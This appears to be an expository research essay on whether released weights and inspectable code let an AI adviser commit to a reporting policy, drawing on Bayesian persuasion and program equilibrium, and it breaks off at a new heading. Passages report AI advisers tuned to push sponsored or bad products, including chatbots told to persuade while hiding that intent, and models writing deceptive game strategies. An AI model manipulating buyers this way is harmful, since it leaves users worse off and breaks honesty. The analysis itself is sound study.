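# Whether released weights and inspectable code commit an AI system to a reporting policy

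## What commitment means in persuasion, and what an AI release contains

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the sender, can influence another, the receiver, by controlling what information the receiver gets. The sender cannot pay or threaten the receiver. It can only choose a rule for what it will report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its name and standard form, and economists have since applied it to school grades, bank stress tests, medical research and the placement of speed traps.

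The sender's influence depends on the strong assumption that the receiver knows the rule and the sender keeps to it. People can rarely offer that assurance. A software developer perhaps can, by publishing the program, and a language model developer can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that (with the model's architecture) determine its output probabilities for any input. Whether such publication meets the assumption in the economic model depends on exactly what commitment requires and what the developer publishes.

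### The model

The state, written ω, is a fact that the receiver cares about. Sender and receiver start from the same prior, a probability μ(ω) for each state. The sender chooses a reporting policy π(m|ω), which gives the probability of each message m in each state. (Economists also call this a signaling scheme, an experiment or an information structure. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole policy a "signal", which invites confusion with the single message.) In Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the order of play has six steps:

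1. The sender chooses π.
2. The receiver observes which π the sender chose.
3. Chance picks the state according to the prior.
4. Chance picks a message according to π in that state.
5. The receiver observes the message.
6. The receiver acts.

Between the fifth step and the sixth, the receiver works out a posterior, her new probability for each state, by Bayes' rule:

μ(ω|m) = π(m|ω) μ(ω) / Σ π(m|ω′) μ(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

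She then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The formula contains π, so she cannot apply it without the second step. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, say that a signal has no meaning beyond the posterior it induces. If a prosecutor always says "guilty", hearing it does not change a judge's belief.

### An AI shopping adviser

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to win convictions from a judge. The same numbers fit a seller who runs an AI shopping adviser whose data show whether a product is good or bad. The prior probability that the product is good is 0.3. The buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one, and gets 0 if she doesn't buy. If her posterior probability that the product is good is p, buying is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to her, so she buys if p is at least 0.5. The seller earns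 1 from a sale whether the product is good or bad.

With no information the buyer stays at 0.3, where buying would cost her 0.4 on average, and she leaves. An honest adviser, which recommends all the good products and none of the bad, sells 30 percent of the time. The seller can do better. Let the adviser recommend every good product and also a share q of the bad ones. The posterior after a recommendation is then

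0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which stays at or above 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. At q = 3/7 the adviser recommends 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all products, and the buyer takes every one.

| Share of bad products recommended (q) | Posterior after a recommendation | Sales | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full honesty) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
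| 1 (recommends everything) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

No policy can raise the probability of a sale above 0.6. Under any policy, the posteriors must average out to the prior, because a Bayesian cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Each sale needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so if sales happen with probability S, the average posterior is at least 0.5 × S. That average must equal the prior of 0.3, so S cannot exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that this averaging condition is the only limit Bayes' rule puts on the sender.

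At exactly 0.5 the buyer is indifferent, and in the model she then does what the seller prefers. A seller who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can set q slightly below 3/7 and lose almost nothing.

Nobody deceives the buyer in this example. She knows that 70 percent of products are bad and that the adviser recommends three in seven of the bad ones, and buying is still a reasonable response to a recommendation. But half of what she buys is bad, and on average the adviser's information leaves her no better off than buying nothing. Commitment is therefore not the same as honesty or protection for the receiver. A seller can commit to a policy that keeps the whole benefit for itself, and it would prefer that policy to any other.

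### What happens without commitment

Without commitment, the adviser's messages are cheap talk: the sender chooses a message after seeing the state, nothing binds that choice, and the message itself doesn't affect payoffs. If one message made the buyer more likely to buy than the others did, the seller would send it for good and bad products alike. Every message the seller actually sends must therefore lead to the same probability of purchase. The buyer's posteriors after these messages average 0.3, so at least one message leaves her at 0.3 or lower, where she does not buy. Since the probability of purchase is the same after every message, sales are 0.

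Cheap talk can carry some information when the two parties' interests partly agree. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic model (1982), the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed it by a bias b. The sender can credibly name an interval that contains the state, but not the state itself. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues calculate in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) that the most informative equilibrium has seven intervals when b is 0.01 and only two when b is 0.12. The shopping seller wants a sale in both states, so there is no shared interest to make cheap talk informative.

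These predictions assume a sender who optimises every message, and language models do not obviously do that. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role, the models mostly announced the true state plus their bias, which a receiver can easily correct for. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, the models whose output met the format rules scored between 0.82 and 0.96 in the biased conditions, while the theoretical maximum for cheap talk was between 0.18 and 0.53. The zero in the shopping example therefore describes what a rational buyer can count on from a self-interested seller who is free to say anything, not what any given chatbot will say.

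### Fixed, known and binding

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitment assumption into three parts: the sender chooses a policy before the game starts, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then draws its messages from it. The policy must therefore be fixed, known and binding, and each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Suppose first that the seller announces q = 3/7 but can replace the policy after learning which product is on the buyer's screen. If the product is bad, the announced policy produces a sale with probability 3/7, but recommending every product would guarantee a sale if the buyer still believed the announcement. A buyer who expects the replacement returns to her initial belief of 0.3 that the product is good and doesn't buy. If she can also read the replacement policy, the seller's choice of policy can itself signal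 the product's quality, and the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. The probability of a sale stays at 0.6 if she treats any departure from q = 3/7 as proof of a bad product, but falls to 0.3 if she treats any departure from full honesty that way.

How early the seller must fix the policy depends on how many cases the policy covers. Kamenica discusses a school that knows each student's ability before it chooses a grading policy. He argues that this early knowledge does not matter if the student population is large, because the school then faces no uncertainty about the overall mix of abilities and has to apply one public policy to everyone. An adviser that handles thousands of products under one policy is in the same position. That would no longer hold if the seller could retune the policy for each product.

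Now suppose the policy is fixed and binding at q = 3/7, but the buyer cannot see it. She has to guess q, and only the average of her guess affects her decision. If she thinks the adviser is equally likely to be fully honest or to recommend everything, her average is 0.5 and her posterior after a recommendation is 0.46, so she does not buy, even though the true policy would have justified buying. A seller who chooses q in secret also gains nothing by keeping it low, because buyers cannot respond to a q they do not see, so the seller picks q = 1. Buyers who understand this ignore the adviser, and the outcome is the same as under cheap talk.

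A buyer might instead infer the policy from the adviser's track record. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies how policies designed under the standard assumption, which it calls "known commitment", degrade when the receiver has to infer them. The shopping example shows why they would. The policy that is best for the seller under known commitment leaves no room for the buyer to overestimate q. If she has watched the adviser handle seven bad products and it happened to recommend four of them instead of three, she estimates q at 4/7, her posterior drops to 0.43, and the seller loses the sale.

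Real shoppers mostly know neither the adviser's policy nor its track record. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles high, 22.4 percent of participants picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. (The similarity to the 0.6 above is a coincidence.) In another group, the researchers warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, but 55.5 percent still chose one, and the drop was not statistically significant. These results suggest that people follow recommendations from policies they do not know, which the model's rational buyer would refuse to do. I would not read this as a failure of Bayes' rule, since a warning that the adviser promotes some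 products gives people very little information about q.

The remaining condition, binding, fails if the seller publishes the policy with q = 3/7 and leaves it unchanged, but generates the messages some other way. A trusting buyer would then buy everything and lose 0.4 per product on average. A buyer who realises that nothing ties the messages to the published policy will ignore it. In intermediate cases, a message comes from the announced policy only with some probability ρ. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) models a recommendation platform of this kind.

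Outside computing, the conditions often come from different institutions. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials. Researchers must enter the design in a public registry before they enrol anyone, which makes it fixed and known. Departing from the design invalidates the study, which makes the design binding. The law binds prosecutors, since the US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that they must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A soft-drink maker that runs a public taste test needs neither a registry nor a court, because the audience watches both the test and the result.

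### What a developer can publish

Dughmi and Xu describe a reporting policy as an algorithm that takes a state as input and outputs a signal, possibly using internal randomness. A language model with a shopping prompt fits that description almost exactly, which is largely why publishing one looks like publishing a policy. But the algorithm has several parts, and a developer can release some and keep others private.

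One part is the weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Running the model also requires the architecture, which specifies the arithmetic to do with the weights, and the inference code, which is the program that does it. An open-weight release normally includes all three, so anyone can download and run the model, but it usually omits the training data. Another part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer (whoever runs the model that the receiver talks to) places before the user's text. The last part is the decoding settings, which control how the program draws text from the model's probabilities.

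The parts work together as follows. The inference code cuts the system prompt and the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them through the network. The network returns a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The code turns the scores into probabilities,

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j,

draws one token, adds it to the input, and repeats until the text ends. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. T is the temperature, the best-known decoding setting. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the code simply takes that token every time.

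Temperature can determine whether the buyer should buy. Suppose an adviser answers with a single token, "Buy" or "Skip". For good products, "Buy" scores so far above "Skip" that temperature makes no visible difference. For bad products, "Buy" has a probability of 3/7 at temperature 1, or odds of 3 to 4. At temperature T, those odds become (3/4)^(1/T).

| Temperature | q | Posterior after "Buy" | Sales |
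|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |

The weights are identical in all four rows. At temperature 0 the adviser is fully honest, and at temperature 2 a buyer who knows the policy should ignore the advice.

The system prompt can change behaviour much more. Salvi and colleagues also ran a chat condition in which the model placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, and 26.8 percent of participants chose one. The condition that produced 61.2 percent used the same interface and five models but added an instruction to persuade. When the instruction was to persuade while hiding that intent, the figure was 40.7 percent. Two of the five models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, have openly published weights, and the researchers found no significant differences between any pair of models within each condition.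 The downloaded weights would have been the same in every condition.

### From texts to a reporting policy

Even with weights, code, prompt and settings all in hand, one has only a probability for each text given each input. The reporting policy is a probability for each message given each state. Getting from one to the other takes two further ingredients:

π(m|ω) = Σ D(x|ω) × P(m|s, x), where the sum runs over all product descriptions x.

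Here D(x|ω) is how often a product in state ω comes with description x, s is the system prompt, and P(m|s, x) is the total probability of all texts that count as message m. A full release determines the probability of each text, but not D or which texts count as which message.

The descriptions matter because the adviser can't directly observe whether a product is bad. It sees a listing, some reviews, and perhaps a return rate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory can accommodate this by defining the state as the most informative evidence the sender could produce, but the buyer still cares about the product. An adviser running at temperature 0 gives a fixed answer to each listing, yet it can have q = 3/7 if three in seven bad products have listings that lead it to say "Buy". If sellers rewrite their listings, q can change even though the model stays the same.

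Sellers have reason to rewrite their listings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed language models pairs of products with matched prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one listing. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and used the premium to measure the sentence's value. Six kinds of cue each won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but their premiums ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Some cues, such as a claim about sales, carried information that a sensible adviser might well respond to. A more telling comparison was between "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which state the same fact. The first wording earned one of the largest premiums in the study. The reference model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and each trial was a forced choice between two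 product cards, so the size of the premiums may not carry over to current shopping agents. Buecheler and colleagues treat each premium as conditional on the model, prompt and decoding configuration.

Deciding which texts count as which message is simple for one-word answers but harder for ordinary advice. Suppose the adviser warmly recommends all good products and 30 percent of bad ones, and calls another 20 percent of bad ones "decent for the price". A buyer who counts both phrases as recommendations faces q = 0.5 and should not buy. A buyer who has learned to distinguish them knows that "decent for the price" means bad. After a warm recommendation, her posterior is 0.59 and she should buy.

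Hasani Balyani and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their measurements. Their original procedure took the first number in each message and fitted a single line from those numbers to the state. Some prompts led models to write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, so the procedure treated an interval's index and an interval's endpoint as values on the same scale. In one condition, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition from the theory in 80 percent of its messages, but the procedure scored it at 0.17, or nearly uninformative, on a scale where 1 is full revelation. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the same messages scored 0.54.

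### The question about publication

Theorists disagree about whether an AI system can commit, and most of the disagreement is in their assumptions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, list model weights as a possible commitment device, alongside software code, company bylaws and constitutions. They study a setting where each player can access the others' inner workings, but add that this access is only partial in most practical settings. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) also treats restrictions built into an AI as commitment devices, and its benchmark assumes that the other side can observe which AI a user has chosen. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead hold that language-model advisers speak after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to an externally verified policy, so they use cheap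 talk rather than Bayesian persuasion as their framework.

Publication is the obvious way to try to turn the second situation into the first. Suppose the seller posts the weights of an adviser for which q is 3/7 under the seller's own prompt and settings. A buyer opens the seller's website, asks about a product, and reads "Buy". She should follow the advice if the policy behind it is fixed, known to her, and binding on what the website sends. Which of these three conditions does posting the file satisfy?

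## The view that publishing a model commits it

On the most favourable view, posting the file satisfies all three conditions. The policy is fixed because the file existed before the buyer arrived, known because anyone can download the file, and binding because a program does what its instructions specify. Duclaux and colleagues assume something close to this when they list model weights among commitment devices. The best support for this view comes from a branch of game theory in which players submit programs that can read each other's code.

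### What a published program fixes

A verbal promise about future advice is incomplete. For example, "We recommend good products" does not specify what the adviser will tell a buyer about a kettle with forty reviews and a high return rate. A program does specify this, because it assigns a probability to every reply for every input, including inputs nobody anticipated. Game theorists call such a specification a complete contingent plan, and a reporting policy is one example. If its prompt, settings and stream of products are held constant, a published adviser is an algorithm that implements exactly one reporting policy, in the sense of Dughmi and Xu.

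Publication also explains how the receiver can observe π, which the economic model assumes but does not account for. Dughmi and Xu mention the usual justification for this assumption, which is that a sender who expects to deal with receivers repeatedly has to weigh a quick gain against its credibility. A new seller has no credibility to lose, but posting weights might let it commit on its first day. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) makes a similar argument about game theory in general. Equilibrium analysis assumes that players somehow come to know each other's strategies, and readable source code shows concretely how they could.

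Released weights are also hard to take back. A company can rewrite a promise on its website overnight, but once other people have downloaded a model, it can't delete their copies, and anyone who has one can run it. If the seller edits the posted file after learning which product is on the buyer's screen, a buyer who kept the original can show that the two files differ. However, releasing the file doesn't stop the seller from putting a different model behind its website.

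### Programs that compare files

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard test case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues use, both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two rational players both defect and get 0 each.

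In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

A one-line program can sustain cooperation. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back through Rubinstein (1998) and Howard (1988) to McAfee (1984). The program needs its own text to make the comparison. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that the rules of the game can supply that text, or the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.

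Suppose both players submit this copy-matching program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program in the hope of getting 3, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. This differs from the ordinary game, where a player can defect without affecting the other's move, because any change to a player's program here also changes how the opponent's program responds.

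The copy-matching program compares the text it receives with its own, without running or interpreting that text. Tennenholtz builds on the fact that programs are both sets of instructions and files that can be compared with other files, and this equilibrium needs only the comparison. A later article, also titled *Program equilibrium*, describes Howard's version as a BASIC program that only printed "Same Program" when given a program identical to itself and "Different Program" otherwise.

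### Programs that prove things about each other

Comparing texts is a fragile basis for cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the copy-matching program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two programs defect against each other. Critch and colleagues study a program that looks at behaviour instead. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Given a length limit k, it does the following:

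1. It reads the opponent's source code.
2. It goes through every possible proof of up to k characters, looking for one which shows that the opponent will cooperate with it.
3. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, since no proof of cooperation exists. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided k is large enough for it to find the proof.

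DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program cooperates only if it proves that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Let p be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". If a proof of p within the length limit exists, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, which makes p true. The proof system can itself establish this conditional, "if p has a proof, then p". Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove such a conditional, it can prove p outright. Critch and colleagues use a version with bounded proof lengths, which guarantees that the proof of p is short enough to find once k is large. They outline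 the argument in four steps:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate".
2. Show that if the programs can verify Ψ, they can also verify that both will cooperate.
3. Since verifying cooperation makes each program cooperate, Ψ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ, which the programs can find. They therefore cooperate.

If both players use DUPOC, each gets 2. A player who switches to a program that defects against DUPOC gets 0, because DUPOC defects in return, so the pair of DUPOCs is an equilibrium. DUPOC also cooperates with many differently written programs, as long as their cooperation is easy to verify. If an opponent is written in what Critch and colleagues call "spaghetti code" and DUPOC cannot analyse it within its limit, DUPOC defects even if the opponent cooperates.

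Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the action it observes.

The small chance of unconditional cooperation, ε, stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.05, a chain of simulations contains 20 program runs on average, and the cooperation at its end is passed back through the chain, so both players cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with more than two players, each simulation can start several new ones and the total can grow out of control.

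### What a buyer would have to check

Copy-matching works well for weights because they are a long string of bits. Two people can compare their files exactly, or compare short digests computed from them, without knowing what the numbers do. A buyer can confirm this way that she has the same file as everyone else.

But she learns nothing about q from the comparison. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a matching text is informative because each player chose the copy-matching program and already knows what it does. The buyer has no adviser of her own whose q she knows, so if she compares the seller's file with a second copy, she learns only that the files match. A match helps her find q only if someone already knows q for that file. If a laboratory has established that a certain file has q = 3/7 under the seller's prompt, settings and product range, then every buyer with a matching file can use that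 figure, provided the prompt, settings and product range also match.

Even then, comparing files can give the wrong answer about whether behaviour has changed. If a developer stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, the new file fails the comparison, although the model's advice may be almost unchanged. Changing the temperature can also alter q without changing the weights.

DUPOC's test is much closer to the one the buyer needs. She could adopt the rule "buy after a recommendation only if there is a proof, of at most k characters, that the adviser recommends no more than 3/7 of bad products". If the proof system is sound and the proof's assumptions hold, she then never buys at a posterior below 0.5. The seller's best response is an adviser with a provable q of 3/7, which gives the same 0.6 probability of a sale as the standard theory. The logic is simpler than when DUPOC plays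 against itself, because the adviser's recommendations do not depend on the buyer's rule, so there is no circularity that would require Löb's theorem.

Randomness is not an obstacle in principle. Critch and colleagues define a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with at least a given probability, and then cooperates with that probability itself. If the probability is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time. Searching for a proof by trying every string takes time exponential in the proof's length, but Critch and colleagues observe that the search ends almost immediately if the right proof comes first in the list. A seller could therefore publish a proof with the weights, and buyers would only have to check it.

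Someone still has to find the proof, and the weights alone are not enough for one, because q also depends on which descriptions bad products have. A proof about the model could at most establish something like "for any listing with a return rate above 20 percent, the probability of 'Buy' is at most 3/7". That would bound q if all bad products had such listings, but the buyer would need another source to confirm that they do.

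Proving how a program behaves is also laborious for programs far smaller than a language model. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how twelve programs, most of them a few lines long, play against each other. Running the programs' proof searches was computationally impractical, so they instead proved the outcomes in Lean, a proof-checking language. The formalization took about two months and 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. It settled 69 of the 78 pairings, and the other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Much of the effort went into the logic of programs that reason about provability, which a shopping adviser would not require, so the line count is a poor guide to how much work the buyer's proof would take. But the project shows that even a short program's behaviour can be hard to prove. For a neural network with billions of parameters, a public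 file is not enough reason to assume that a usable proof exists.

Program equilibrium can involve language models without anyone reading their weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs to submit to open-source games, and observed both cooperative and deceptive strategies. The readable program commits the player in these games, and the model that writes it can stay private.

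### Who gains when both sides can commit

Even if the buyer could read q perfectly, program equilibrium would not single out the outcome of Bayesian persuasion. Tennenholtz proves that the equilibrium payoffs of a program game are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones, meaning that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. In the shopping example, both parties can guarantee themselves 0, the buyer by never buying and the seller because a sale never lowers its payoff. Every row of the earlier table meets that standard, from full honesty to no sales at all.

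The range is so wide because the buyer submits a program too. She could publish a purchasing agent that buys only if it can verify that q is at most 0.2. The seller's best response is then q = 0.2, which yields sales of 0.44 and gives the buyer an expected gain of 0.16, compared with zero in the standard theory. This works only if her rule binds her. If the seller posted q = 0.4 anyway, a recommendation would leave her belief that the product is good at 0.52, and she would be tempted to buy. Bayesian persuasion assumes that only the sender can commit. If publishing a program is enough to commit, anyone making that assumption has to explain why buyers cannot commit the same way.

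### Knowing a program only in part

Duclaux and colleagues also model cases between having all the relevant information about a program and having none. Each program in their model receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program in a known library, and a rule called a transparency map determines which belief each actual opponent produces. The game is Tennenholtz's when the belief always puts probability 1 on the true opponent, and the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

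A program such as DUPOC then needs a way to act when it is unsure which opponent it faces. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with individually, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, which the paper calls caution. If it gives probability 0.6 to a copy of itself and 0.4 to a program that always defects, it cooperates at α = 0.5 and defects at α = 0.8. When it cooperates, it is no longer protected against exploitation, since the actual opponent may be the defector.

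The same idea works for the buyer. Suppose the seller can post either an adviser with q = 0.2 or one with q = 1, and her inspection always leaves her 80 percent confident in the correct answer. If the seller posts q = 0.2, her average estimate of q is 0.36, which is below 3/7, and she follows recommendations. If it posts q = 1, her average is 0.84 and she ignores them. The seller does better with q = 0.2, so an imperfect reading is enough to discipline it. (As in the model of Duclaux and colleagues, she takes the belief as given and does not reason further about which file the seller would want to post.)

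Duclaux and colleagues tested how much transparency players need in order to cooperate, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above and a library of eight programs. Two of these always play the same action, and four simulate the opponent against fixed test programs and react to the result. The others are DUPOC and its mirror image, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect. Under full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. To see which of these a population would reach, they simulated a process in which a program's share grows whenever it earns more than the average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. When they added two programs designed to defect against particular proof-searchers, the share of populations ending in full cooperation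 fell to 97.5 percent.

For partial transparency, they gave each program a belief concentrated on programs similar to its true opponent. A behavioural measure of similarity counted the opponents against which two programs act differently. A syntactic measure counted the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the code. They defined the transparency level as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

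| Caution (α) | Behavioural similarity | Syntactic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural similarity and α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, while at 0.48 every simulated population reaches full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations settle on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle. Whether each caution level has a single threshold depends on a convention about two pairings that the unsolved proof-length problem leaves open. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still sustains full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation also appears at some low transparencies and disappears in between.

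These numbers are the best evidence for a moderate version of the view, that publication can commit a player even if nobody fully understands what it published. They do not measure how much transparency a weights file provides. The researchers computed behavioural similarity from a complete table of how each program plays against every other, and each program has a list of the eight possible opponents. A buyer who downloads an adviser has no such table or list. Duclaux and colleagues write that the theory needs much more work before it applies to realistic settings, especially to bridge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. They expect some help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations.

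They also prove a result for the case without that help. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that acts differently but leaves the opponent's belief unchanged. In any equilibrium without randomization, such a player takes its best action given what the opponent does, as it would in a game without programs. If both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the game without programs. In the shopping example, a seller that publishes its weights is no better off than one that chooses q in secret if buyers cannot tell a file with q = 3/7 from one with q = 1.

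## The view that a policy nobody reads is no commitment

A buyer who can tell a good file from a bad one, but doesn't check, puts no more pressure on the seller than a buyer who can't tell them apart. Economists who study games in which one player moves first have long held that a fixed action has strategic value only if the other player observes it. On this view, a file that the seller posts but nobody opens doesn't commit the seller to anything, even though it may be fixed and binding, because nobody knows what it contains.

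Thomas Schelling discussed the point informally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, summarise his two conditions for an advantageous commitment: it must be irreversible, and the rival must reliably learn of it. The second condition is needed because a commitment works by changing what the rival does, and an action the rival never observes cannot do that. Models of security patrols rest on the same condition. Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that the defender in these models can commit to a random patrol schedule because an attacker can watch many patrols before acting. If the attacker could not watch, he writes, a model in which nobody commits would arguably be more natural.

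### Noise in Bagwell's model

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in the other player's view of the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller use a small game, similar to Bagwell's example, to show why. A leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in German marks.

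| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. The leader earns more from C than from S whatever the follower plays, so if they move simultaneously, both play C and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80, so commitment is worth 1.60 to the leader.

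Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and that the leader plays S for certain. In equilibrium the follower's expectations are correct, so she knows that he played S. If the signal shows C, she concludes that it is wrong and plays S. But then the leader could switch to C without affecting her move and get 6.40, so this is not an equilibrium. If the leader plays C for certain, the follower ignores the signal and plays C, and the leader gains nothing by switching. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning without randomization, and the leader gets the same 3.20 as if the follower had seen nothing. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

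Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding randomization. They show that his game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomize, that comes close to the commitment outcome when the noise is small. In the game above, with error rate ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, and his occasional C gives the follower a reason to look at the signal. A signal of C is then equally likely to be correct or mistaken, which leaves her indifferent between her two moves. She answers an S signal with S, and a C signal with S a little under half the time if ε is small. The exact probability, (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), makes the leader indifferent too. His average payoff is 4.78 when ε is 1 percent and 4.60 when it is 10 percent.

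The game also has a second mixed equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays S and earns little more than 3.20. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one near 4.80. However, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, cite Oechssler and Schlag, who found that almost all the evolutionary and learning processes they considered led to the outcome without commitment. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that small noise typically leaves at least one noise-free outcome approximately intact, but they do not claim that this is always the leader's favourite.

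### What players did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested the game on 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin. They assigned 40 students to each of three error rates (0, 1 and 10 percent), half as leaders and half as followers. Each student played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. At the 1 and 10 percent rates, the leader wrote his move on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside, which was all the follower saw before choosing. Another 22 students played ten rounds at the 10 percent error rate.

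| Error rate | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 percent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that when there is noise, no leader plays S and followers ignore an S signal and play C. At the 10 percent error rate, inexperienced players leaned toward the prediction for leaders, but they moved away from it as they gained experience. Followers who received an S signal under noise played C in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5 percent. Followers who saw S without noise played C more often, in 10.4 percent of cases.

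Huck and Müller's explanation is that followers treat the signal as if it were the move itself, and leaders learn to rely on this. The leaders' final choices are also consistent with the equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens, but few followers saw a C signal late in the sessions, so it is hard to tell from the data whether players were randomizing in a sophisticated way or followers simply trusted the signal. Either way, noise alone did not destroy commitment. But the students received their signals for free and did not have to decide whether to look.

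### A price on looking

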